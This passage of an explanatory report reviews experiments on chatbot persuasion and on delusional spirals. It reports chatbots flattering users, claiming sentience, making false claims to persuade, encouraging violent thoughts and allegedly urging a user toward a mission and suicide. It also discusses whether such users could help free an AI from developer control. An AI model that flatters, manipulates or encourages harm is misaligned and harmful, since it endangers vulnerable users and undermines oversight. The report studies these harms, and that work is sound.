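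Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the same spore to people who don't share its aims and watching whether the persona keeps promoting those aims or drops them. Lopez found a few personas that opposed the whole spiral movement, but they seemed only to repeat their users' opinions of it.

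## How far conversation changes what people believe and do

Even a persona that kept the same aim for years would need users to act on it. Researchers have run large experiments on whether chatbots can change people's minds and, more recently, on whether they can get people to sign petitions or part with money. In most of these experiments, the researchers told the chatbot what to argue for, so the results show how a conversation can affect people, but they don't show what chatbots attempt when nobody has told them to persuade.

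### How to read the numbers

Most of the experiments share a basic design. Participants rate their agreement with a statement, such as a proposed policy, from 0 to 100. A random selection of them then talk to a chatbot that argues for the statement, while a control group typically chats with one about something else. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again, and the effect is

(average final rating after persuasion) − (average final rating in the control group)

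An effect of 10 percentage points measures how far participants moved on average, so it doesn't mean that a tenth of them changed sides. Nobody would change sides if everyone moved from 20 to 30, but everyone would if they all moved from 45 to 55, even though none of them moved far. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, compares a 10-point shift to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer, talking to the barman, and leaving lukewarm about beer but still preferring white wine.

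Researchers also report effects on petitions and donations in percentage points, but the unit has a different meaning there. A rise of 10 points means ten more people in every hundred signed the petition, or the average participant donated 10p more of a £1 bonus.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest of these studies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 76,977 British adults discuss 707 political issues with 19 language models. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven, which took nine minutes. The average version of the chatbot moved their views by 9.4 points. Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no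 clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one, but conversation's advantage in the larger study was only about three points, which is easy to miss without a very large sample.

Hackenburg and colleagues then looked at what made some chatbots more persuasive than others. Giving a model personal details about the participant added less than one point, and training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6. Instructions mattered more. A model told to supply facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one told only to be as persuasive as it could. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points.

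Training after the initial stage mattered most to how persuasive a model was. In one method, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and a second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about six points to nine, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Many people could run a model of that size on a laptop. It is too unreliable for long projects, so persuasiveness evidently doesn't depend on a long task horizon.

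OpenAI's own retraining had a similar effect. The 27 March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted people's views by 11.8 points, compared with 8.6 for the August 2024 version. Lopez blames the March update for the surge in spiral personas. But persuading strangers about rail policy is very different from convincing a user that a chatbot has become conscious, and the experiment doesn't show that the update caused the surge.

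The gain in persuasion came with a loss of accuracy. Fact-checking rated 81% of the chatbots' claims as accurate across the whole study, but the share fell to 62% for the March GPT-4o when it was told to use information. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among those initially opposed, with about 30% of its claims false. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to fabricate evidence, it became less accurate but no more persuasive.

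In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued either for or against it. Both kinds of conversation changed average belief substantially. Instructing the chatbot to say only accurate things made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them. Participants also trusted AI more after the chatbot had argued for the conspiracy than after it had argued against it, which is worrying if that trust carries into later conversations.

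### Contests with paid experts

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues could report only that AI-generated content can match human writing in experiments. By June, there was evidence that AI was more persuasive than experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading models with people who had strong reasons to win, in 18,978 typed conversations. The people included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They helped choose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

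The AI systems beat ordinary members of the public by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9 and the elite debaters by 4.6. Of the participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader, depending on the group. The researchers then showed 43 of the debaters what the AI would have written at any point in their past conversations and let them practise against it. The debaters made more factual claims afterwards but still lost to the AI by 4.1 points.

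The AI's advantage over the coached debaters finally disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write messages of about 50 words at human speed. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken a minute and a half over each, while the AI had written 294 words almost instantly. At full speed it won by making about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 for the slowed version, and there is no sign that it used a technique people lack. Participants were almost no more likely to feel that a persuader had made things up when more of its claims were false.

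Experiments on elections test whether conversation can also change opinions that people hold more firmly. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments around the 2024 American presidential election, the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, and a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelics. Voters had three to five exchanges with a chatbot that supported one of the leading candidates or one side of the measure. The chatbot shifted both their preferences and how they said they would vote, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts the effects at several times those of typical political advertisements. However, the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), and they may not have voted as they said they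 would.

### How long the effects last

The study with 77,000 people found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up on the contests with experts after five to ten months, when 2,782 of the participants rated the issues again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

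Judging by these figures, most of the change seems to fade quickly while a small part lasts. If 40% of an effect remained after one month and it kept shrinking at that rate, about 0.01% would be left after ten months. Instead, about 14% was left, and for most of these people ten months had passed. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and instructions. Two points is a small effect to build a movement on, but it is a surprising amount to remain from a 14-minute conversation with a stranger.

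### From belief to action

Following a plan requires people to act, and some researchers have measured changes in what people do. In a further experiment with the canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and the chance to donate any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6p over the control group, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3p. Canvassers are probably not at their best when typing to strangers, but the AI was clearly effective. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered the participants another £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much the participants gave.

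In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website, entered a name and email address and agreed to receive updates. After about seven minutes of conversation with an AI, signing rose by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

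Across versions of the chatbot, the effect on support for a petition was essentially uncorrelated with the effect on signing it. Instructions to supply information were among the best at raising support but the worst at getting people to sign. They raised the signing rate by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for instructions that let the model combine every technique. With only 15 versions in one experiment and eight in the other, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate correlation. But they also found that the changes in attitude came mostly from people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already had, so the chatbot didn't need to change many signers' beliefs to get them to sign.

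Google DeepMind researchers compared beliefs and actions in nine experiments on manipulation, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*). Participants chose between two investment funds, two food supplements or two sides of a policy question. Some read cards that favoured one option, while others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden instruction to promote it. In one condition, the researchers also told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear and guilt. In the other, they told it not to deceive. The funds, supplements and campaign groups were fictional, but participants believed that their money was at stake.

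The percentages below are calculated from the counts that Akbulut and colleagues published. The rows on switching include only people who initially preferred the other option.

| What participants did | Cards | AI with a goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the promoted fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Staked a bonus on their investment plan | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Switched sides on the policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
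| Agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Donated to a campaign group | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Switched to the promoted supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Gave up a bonus for a trial of it | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The AI affected people's opinions much more than what they did with their money. In the finance experiments, it raised switching by nearly 30 points over the cards, but staking money by only about 10. For policy and health, the difference in staking money was too small to be statistically reliable. The action rows include everybody, so they are not strictly comparable with the opinion rows, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

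On policy questions, telling the model to manipulate people raised the share of manipulative replies from 8.8% to 30.3%, but did not make people significantly more likely to switch sides or sign. The researchers counted the tactics only on these questions, where appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change. In most of these experiments, the one-sided argument seems to have persuaded people, whether or not the model also tried to frighten them. On health questions, however, the honest version did no better than the cards, and the manipulative version did better than both.

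Costello and colleagues also found a gap between belief and behaviour. Chatbots that promoted conspiracy theories raised people's belief in them but had little effect on the mock social media posts those people then wrote, whereas chatbots that argued against the theories changed the posts considerably. People may hesitate to repeat in public ideas they only half believe, which would slow the spread of strange ideas between users.

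Advice can also change what people do without changing what they believe. *What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans in July 2026 and gave a random selection of them up to five minutes to discuss inflation and their own spending with an AI assistant. They already had an opinion about inflation and wanted to know what to do about it. Most asked about their household budgets, and the assistant generally recommended cutting back. The conversation left their understanding of inflation largely unchanged, but it changed how their expectations about prices affected their planned and actual spending. An experiment that measured only beliefs would have missed most of this effect. These conversations are also much closer to ordinary chatbot use than a debate about rail policy is.

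### A chain from conversation to lasting action

To see how these results combine, suppose a chatbot with a million users began promoting a cause, and only some of those users continued at each step toward lasting action.

| Step | Share who continue | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Use the chatbot | | 1,000,000 |
| Discuss the cause with it for ten minutes | 2% | 20,000 |
| Change their minds | 10% | 2,000 |
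| Act on it | 20% | 400 |
| Are still acting a month later | 20% | 80 |

The result is a product,

N × e × p × a × s

where N is the number of users, e the share who engage, p the share persuaded, a the share of those who act, and s the share who are still acting after a month. Doubling any of the shares doubles the result, but some have more room to grow than others. A perfect persuader, with p equal to 1, would finish with 800 people. If everybody engaged and the chatbot were no more persuasive than before, 4,000 would remain. Engagement is the bottleneck here, and it is the one step that a paid experiment largely takes care of, because the researchers recruit people and pay them to have the conversation.

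The petition results suggest that a system that acts through its users would do best with those who already want roughly what it promotes. Suppose 8,000 of the 20,000 people who discussed the cause already agreed with it but had never acted on it. If the conversation got a fifth of them to act, that would be 1,600 people, four times as many as acted because they changed their minds.

### Why sceptics expect less outside the laboratory

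Simon argues that getting people's attention is much harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate that persuading one voter with a chatbot costs between $48 and $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. The conversation itself costs almost nothing, so most of that money presumably pays for getting people to take part.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) provides the best evidence for this position. Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or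 about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't make its users sit through a debate.

The covert effect might be small because people resist arguments slipped into other conversations, or because they seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot. For elections, Kalla's result is reassuring either way. But if the second reason explains it, a chatbot could have far more influence over users on subjects they raise every day, such as their work, their health or the chatbot itself.

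Other sceptical arguments are weaker or also give reason for concern. Sceptics are right that returns to model size are diminishing, since each extra point or two of persuasion takes ten times the computing power. This makes a superhumanly persuasive AI less likely, but it also means that small, cheap models are nearly as persuasive as large ones, so it doesn't ease the concern about short-horizon systems.

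In experiments, strong prior beliefs have protected people from persuasion less than one might hope. In *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026), AI systems challenged 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 election, and the strongest believers shifted their views the most. This isn't good evidence that AI could talk firm believers into something untrue, because these participants also had the furthest to move and the chatbots were arguing for something true.

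Competing messages are a better safeguard. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, a later correction undid the effect of chatbots that had promoted conspiracy theories. In politics, opponents will usually supply the correction, but someone who privately asks a chatbot whether to leave a job or trust a friend may not hear another view unless they look for one. People may also learn to resist AI persuasion, and *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) suggests that a short lesson can help.

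Tadepalli adds that if every campaign and intelligence agency had superhuman persuasion available, someone should have noticed it working by now, and he finds no evidence that anyone has. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that American campaigns experimented with AI texting before the 2026 midterms, sometimes to persuade voters. Tadepalli's argument has some force, but if rival campaigns used the same tools, their effects would partly cancel out, and a shift of about a point would be hard to distinguish from the effects of everything else that moves an election.

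### What repeated contact might add

Nearly all these results come from single conversations between strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues list this among the limits of their work. They don't know whether repeated conversations would sustain or compound the effect, or whether people would respond the same way when much more than £1 was at stake.

Both could matter a lot in the invented example. Suppose 10,000 devoted users talk to the chatbot about the cause every day, so the engagement share is 1. With the other shares unchanged, 1,000 of them change their minds, 200 act and 40 are still acting after a month. If the daily conversations keep all 200 acting, the group produces more lasting action than the million ordinary users did. Barnes had this kind of repeated contact in mind in 2021. Kalla's experiment lasted long enough to test something like this, but its subject came up by chance and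 the participants had not chosen the chatbot.

Some users form the kind of relationship that the experiments leave out. Burtell and Woodside describe research which found that users of Replika, a companion app, began sharing intimate details of their lives fairly quickly. Burtell and Woodside expected such familiarity to make persuasion easier and subtler. This guess is plausible, since people generally take more notice of friends than of strangers, but long acquaintance could equally teach users when a chatbot tends to be wrong.

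On current evidence, one short conversation can shift the average opinion of people who take part by around ten points, and get perhaps one in six of them to sign something they otherwise wouldn't have. No controlled experiment has measured whether a year of conversations with a trusted chatbot can get someone to give up a career, hand over their savings or work for a cause they used to reject. Researchers could follow willing users for longer than eight weeks, but they cannot ethically try to talk people into ruining themselves. Evidence about acts that serious has to come from people who have already done them.

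## Delusions and harmful acts after long chatbot conversations

Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) recount his case in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. By then the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, had documented almost 300 such episodes, and reporters had linked the serious ones to at least 14 deaths. Many of the people involved had developed delusions, beliefs that stay fixed when the evidence contradicts them.

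### How agreement can build a delusion

Suppose a user remarks that the number plates outside their house seem to form a pattern. The chatbot, whose training rewarded replies that people liked, calls this a perceptive observation. Both messages are now in the context window, so the model writes its next reply as the continuation of a conversation in which the pattern is real. The user asks who might be behind it, and the chatbot's suggestions are added to the context too. If the memory feature saves a note that the user is investigating coded number plates, the next day's conversation starts from that premise. The model doesn't need to plan any of this, and it writes each reply in seconds.

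Chandra and colleagues used a simulation to test whether sycophancy could mislead even a perfectly rational user. The user starts out undecided between a true hypothesis and a false one. In each of 100 rounds she states an opinion, and the chatbot replies with one piece of evidence. Any given piece has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing the other way, so a user who trusts the chatbot multiplies her odds on whichever side the evidence favours by

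(3/5) / (2/5) = 1.5

Once she has received 12 more pieces of evidence for the false hypothesis than against it, her odds on it are 1.5^12, or about 130 to 1. That is above the 99% certainty that Chandra and colleagues count as a catastrophic spiral.

In the simulation, an impartial chatbot picks its evidence at random and very rarely leads a user to become certain of a falsehood. A sycophantic chatbot has no goal beyond agreeing with the user's latest message, so it picks or invents evidence for whatever opinion the user has just stated. A user who leans towards the false hypothesis states it more often, gets more support for it and becomes more convinced. When the chatbot was always sycophantic, half of the simulated users became certain of the falsehood. Even when only a tenth of its replies were sycophantic, more users became certain of it than with the impartial chatbot.

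Two remedies helped but did not solve the problem. A chatbot that could report only true facts still misled some users by choosing which facts to report. Users who knew the chatbot might be sycophantic did much better, but they could still be misled by one that flattered them about half the time or less. When it flattered them more often, they tended to notice and stop trusting it.

The simulation explains the growth of a suspicion better than its origin. A user who started by giving the false hypothesis one chance in a million would need 46 more pieces of evidence for it than against it to become convinced, instead of 12, and would almost never state it. Somebody who ends up believing in a false universe must have already taken the idea at least half seriously, perhaps because of illness, drugs or a chatbot that brought it up. The simulated user also has no friends or newspapers to consult.

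### What the chat logs contain

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from a chatbot, or whose families did. The logs contain 391,562 messages, and most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. The researchers described 28 behaviours and used a language model to identify them in the messages. On a sample of 560 messages, the model's labels matched those of the majority of human raters 78% of the time.

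More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic in some way. In 37.5% of them the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas, and in 21.2% it implied that it was sentient. About 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. Nine of the logs involved invented scientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light, nine involved AI sentience, and one user tried to found a church.

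In 82 messages, users expressed violent thoughts about other people. The chatbot discouraged violence in only about one in six of these cases. Moore and colleagues give two different figures for how often it encouraged the thoughts, a third and 17%, so the true rate is unclear. One user threatened to kill staff at an AI company that he believed had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he resurrect her first, then take revenge with her beside him.

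In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used logs from 19 users to estimate who influenced whom. Their statistical model predicts whether the next message will endorse a delusion from the delusional messages before it. A message has some initial effect β, which halves every h turns, so after n turns the remaining effect is

β × (1/2)^(n/h)

The effects of successive messages add up if new ones arrive before the old ones have faded.

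| Influence | Initial effect (β) | Half-life in turns (h) | Average accumulated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

The effects are in log-odds, so the 1.09 in the last row means the chatbot's earlier delusional messages roughly tripled the odds of another one. A user's message could prompt a delusional reply immediately, but its effect wore off within a few turns. The chatbot's own messages kept the delusional subject in the conversation for much longer. A statistical model in which the chatbot had no influence on the user fitted the logs significantly worse.

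These estimates show which messages tended to follow which, but not that one caused the other. A user who has not slept for three nights may write increasingly strange messages whatever the chatbot replies. But if the chatbot's text does sustain the delusion, starting a new conversation should remove much of that text's influence, unless product memory or the user brings it back.

Some newer models agree with delusions much less often, but a later release date does not guarantee this. For *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 excerpts from 18 users' logs and had various models write the chatbot's replies. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 produced delusional content in 15.6% of its replies, compared with 86.2% in the original conversations. That comparison exaggerates the improvement, because the researchers had picked excerpts in which the original chatbot behaved badly. When they ran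 GPT-4o itself on the same excerpts, its rate was 50.3%, which is still far higher than GPT-5.4's. Across all the models tested, however, release date did not reliably predict behavior. GPT-4 Turbo, which is older than GPT-4o, had a rate of only 32.3%, while one version of xAI's much newer Grok 4.20 had a rate of about 70%.

The share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm still rose from 30.0% to 41.1% when the researchers put another 350 messages of the user's history before an excerpt. Most safety tests use much shorter conversations. The researchers could not tell from the replay what users would have done after a better reply, because each excerpt continued with what the users had written to the original chatbot.

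### Three cases

In 2025, while going through a divorce, Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Jupiter, Florida, turned to Google's chatbot Gemini for comfort and to talk about video games, according to his family's lawyer, quoted in *Google Gemini was a deadly 'AI wife' for this 36-year-old* (O'Brien, 2026). The rest of the story comes mainly from the complaint his father filed against Google in March 2026, and there is no reported judgment on its claims.

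The complaint alleges that Gemini convinced Gavalas that it was conscious, that they were in love, and that he had been chosen to lead a war to free it from captivity. ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man's death by suicide and 'mass casualty' attempt* reports that Gemini also allegedly convinced him that his father was a foreign intelligence asset. In late September, the complaint says, he went to an area near Miami's airport in tactical gear, armed with knives, to find a humanoid robot and intercept a truck. His alleged mission was to stage a "catastrophic accident" and destroy all records and witnesses. The truck never came, and a few days later he killed himself. The complaint says Gemini urged him to do so.

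Google said that it was reviewing the claims, that it designs Gemini not to encourage violence or self-harm, and that its models "are not perfect". It also said that Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and had repeatedly referred him to a crisis line. Both accounts could be true, in which case the same chatbot gave Gavalas the missions and the warnings, and he acted on the missions.

In the second case, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, in Connecticut in 2025. Her heirs are suing OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT intensified Soelberg's paranoid delusions and helped direct them at his mother. OpenAI has not conceded such claims. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), which discusses the mental health lawsuits in general, the company asked people to reserve judgment and said that initial filings often leave out relevant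 circumstances.

The third case dates from February 2026, when an 18-year-old in a remote area of British Columbia killed eight people. OpenAI said that it had identified the killer's account the previous June for "furtherance of violent activities" and had considered telling the police. It banned the account, but the killer got around the ban by opening a second one. None of this is evidence that ChatGPT encouraged the killer.

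By December 2026, OpenAI faced 33 coordinated lawsuits in San Francisco (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). The families are still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*. Eight state attorneys general filed separate suits on 14 October, and many of their accusations resemble earlier ones against Meta over social media (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The Gavalas suit is a federal case in San Jose.

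### How often conversations distort beliefs and actions

Lawsuits begin with the worst outcomes, so they say little about ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked at 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude during one week in December 2025. Language models read and rated the conversations, so that the researchers could work from summaries and protect users' privacy. They looked for disempowerment potential, meaning the potential of a conversation to distort one of three things:

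- **Beliefs.** Claude might confirm that a government agency is watching the user.
- **Value judgments.** The user might let Claude decide whether they are a good person.
- **Actions.** The user might have Claude write every message to a partner and say when to send it.

About one in 1,300 conversations with Claude had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, and about one in 6,000 had severe potential to distort the user's actions. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software. When Claude distorted beliefs, it most often did so by confirming what users already suspected, sometimes with words such as "CONFIRMED" or "SMOKING GUN", rather than by making up something new.

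A conversation can have the potential to cause harm without causing any. Sharma and colleagues compare this to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's treatment and much of what the patient knows about their own illness. The doctor could do great damage, but most doctors don't. Likewise, a user might read a chatbot's claim that the government is watching them, find it absurd and close the window. Researchers usually can't tell from a single conversation what the user valued beforehand or did afterwards.

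The researchers therefore looked separately for signs of actual effects on users. In 0.048% of conversations, or about one in 2,100, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and some had acted on it. In 0.018%, or about one in 5,600, they seemed to have taken an action that didn't reflect their values. Some had sent messages that Claude wrote and then regretted it, and one summary includes the phrase "it wasn't me". The 0.018% rate is slightly higher than the rate of conversations with severe potential for such actions because the researchers also checked conversations with moderate potential.

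Sharma and colleagues think these rates are too low, since people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may never tell the chatbot. Some of the reports could also be false, because the only evidence is what users typed. At 100 million conversations a day, these rates would amount to 48,000 cases of distorted belief and 18,000 regrettable actions. Many of these actions would be as minor as sending an embarrassing text message.

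Users did not seem to dislike these conversations at the time. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average, which is a problem for any company that trains on such ratings. The share of rated conversations with this potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and the rise may partly reflect a change in which users left ratings.

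OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 of the roughly 800 million weekly users at the time. It also estimates that 0.15% show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, with some overlap between the groups. OpenAI's February 2026 update reported more than 900 million weekly users but gave no new estimates of this kind.

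OpenAI warned that small errors matter a great deal with numbers this low. Suppose 400 users in a million are psychotic or manic, and the company's system detects all of them but also flags 0.03% of everyone else. It would flag about 700 users in a million (0.07%), and about 300 of them would be false alarms.

### Whether the chatbot is to blame

Around one person in 300 worldwide has schizophrenia, and other illnesses also cause psychosis. A service with 800 million users would have hundreds of thousands of psychotic or manic users even if it had no effect on their mental health. To show that ChatGPT made people ill, OpenAI would have to compare its users with similar people who didn't use it, and it has published no such comparison.

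Illness can also come first and lead to the long conversations. People in a manic phase sleep little and talk a lot, and a chatbot is available all night. Delusions have drawn on technology since at least 1919, when psychiatrists described patients who believed that a machine was influencing them through invisible wires. Some people who now have delusions about chatbots might otherwise have had them about radio signals. One plaintiff suing OpenAI has bipolar disorder and says that ChatGPT worsened delusions he already had, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*.

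Psychiatric records avoid some of the bias in lawsuits and donated chat logs, because the patients did not come forward to complain about a chatbot. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search by Danish researchers of the records of nearly 54,000 patients. They found 38 whose notes were compatible with harm from a chatbot, including 11 with delusions, and 32 who seemed to have used one constructively, such as for company or to learn about their illness. Staff had not systematically asked patients about chatbots, so neither number measures how common such effects are.

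*Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* describes 73 patients with psychosis at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee whose notes mentioned AI in a relevant way. The researchers classed 28 of them as having AI psychosis and reported that in most of these cases the AI had amplified an existing problem. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded conversations with one, which supports the idea that some patients build the technology of the day into their illness. However, 61% of the AI psychosis group were in their first psychotic episode, a significantly larger share than among the other patients. Many of them therefore had no long history of psychosis to explain what happened, although they may not have been well before.

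Most of the Vanderbilt cases also came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. That fits the theory that the model's flattery caused them, but the number of people using chatbots was growing quickly, which could also explain the timing. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' use of language models, notes that "AI-associated psychosis" is not an established diagnosis and that the evidence cannot establish cause.

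Researchers cannot ethically assign vulnerable people to a sycophantic chatbot, so *AI Psychosis (2026)* used simulated users built from Reddit users' posting histories. The simulated users' delusion-related language rose by 233% on average relative to a control group, and by much less when the chatbot's replies took account of how delusional the user already sounded. So a chatbot's replies can escalate delusional language in simulation, but simulated users may be more suggestible than real ones. Psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, and researchers at Stanford have planned to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. That comparison could at least show whether the delusions or the chatbot use came first.

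The evidence suggests that chatbots make some existing delusions worse and probably help to start a smaller number. For human control of AI, whether a chatbot influenced what someone did matters more than whether it made them ill. Soelberg might have become paranoid without ChatGPT, but if the lawsuit is right that ChatGPT helped to direct his paranoia at his mother, it still affected who died.

### Why these acts fall short of loss of control

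If even part of the Gavalas complaint is accurate, a chatbot can get a person to do far more than sign a petition. According to the complaint, a man armed himself and travelled to an airport for a system that could not go there itself. He supplied the transport, the equipment and the willingness to take risks. This counts against the claim that conversation never greatly changes what people are willing to do. The case is not evidence about typical users, who might have stopped when the chatbot first mentioned a robot.

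The mission also failed, and it would have failed however loyal the user was, because there was no truck to intercept. People who act on delusions are poor agents for any long project because their plans eventually depend on something that doesn't exist. Someone trying to free an AI system from a company's control would need to know where its computers are and who has access to them, and a chatbot that confirms whatever the user suspects is a bad source of that information.

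The harmful acts usually leave the user unable to help with a longer campaign. Torres lost contact with his family, and Gavalas died within days of his mission. To be useful for years, a follower has to keep a job, some money and the trust of other people. People with severe delusions tend to lose all three. They also attract the attention of relatives, doctors, the police and eventually lawyers, who can act against the chatbot's influence even when the user can't. OpenAI could still change its models while the lawsuits accumulated, so the harm to users was not a loss of control over the system.

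The acts also had no common goal. One user wanted to publish new physics, another to start a church and another to avenge an AI girlfriend, and the logs contain no evidence that they were working together. Beliefs about sentient, captive AI did recur, and these are the most likely to turn users against a developer. But a few isolated people who want to free or avenge a chatbot could not stop its developer from switching it off, though they are a danger to the company's staff.

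Some people in the Claude conversations let the model write their messages and make their decisions while apparently carrying on with the rest of their lives. Users like these would matter more than users with delusions. A manager who did this at work could follow a chatbot's advice for years without becoming ill or behaving strangely, and so would almost certainly not appear in hospital records or lawsuits.

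## Whether millions of conversations with one model push the same way

A manager who lets a chatbot make their decisions affects one company. If a million managers do this and the chatbot leans slightly the same way with all of them, the effect could be much larger. Influence is correlated when it pushes many people the same way because they all consult the same model. This can happen even if the managers have never met, the chatbot has no plan, and no copy of it has any record of what the others wrote.

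### How small pushes add up

A company that serves a million users runs many copies of one model, all with the same weights (the numbers that training sets) and usually the same instructions from the company. Their outputs still differ, because users write different things and the software picks words partly at random. But if training has made the model slightly too encouraging, it will be slightly too encouraging in all of its conversations.

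Suppose a million users ask whether to quit their jobs, and 30% of them would quit within a year without the chatbot's advice. If the advice raises each person's chance to 31%, another 10,000 people quit. If they decide independently, chance alone typically moves the total by only about 460. The advice's effect would therefore be clear in the total, though nobody could see it in a single conversation.

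People who consult the same model may not decide independently, however. For N decisions with equal variance, where any two have a correlation of r, the standard deviation of the average is

σ × √(r + (1 − r)/N)

where σ is the standard deviation of a single decision. With N at one million, the square root is 0.001 if r is 0 and about 0.1 if r is 0.01. In the example, a correlation of 0.01 would increase the typical swing in resignations from 460 people to about 46,000. That correlation is far too weak for anyone to notice by comparing two users.

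The formula describes swings that users share, not a constant bias. If one release of the model is bold about careers and the next is cautious, resignations will rise and then fall, and over many releases these changes will roughly cancel out. But if every release is a little too encouraging, the effect will remain however many users or releases one averages over. Such a bias may not even show up as correlation, because adding one percentage point to everybody's chance of quitting leaves r almost unchanged.

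People's decisions are correlated even without AI, because people read the same news and live through the same recessions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual correlation between human forecasters' errors. If decisions about jobs are correlated to a similar degree, raising the correlation from 0.10 to 0.11 would make the swings about 5% larger, not a hundred times larger. The arithmetic therefore gives more reason to worry about constant bias than about shared swings.

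### An update and an edit

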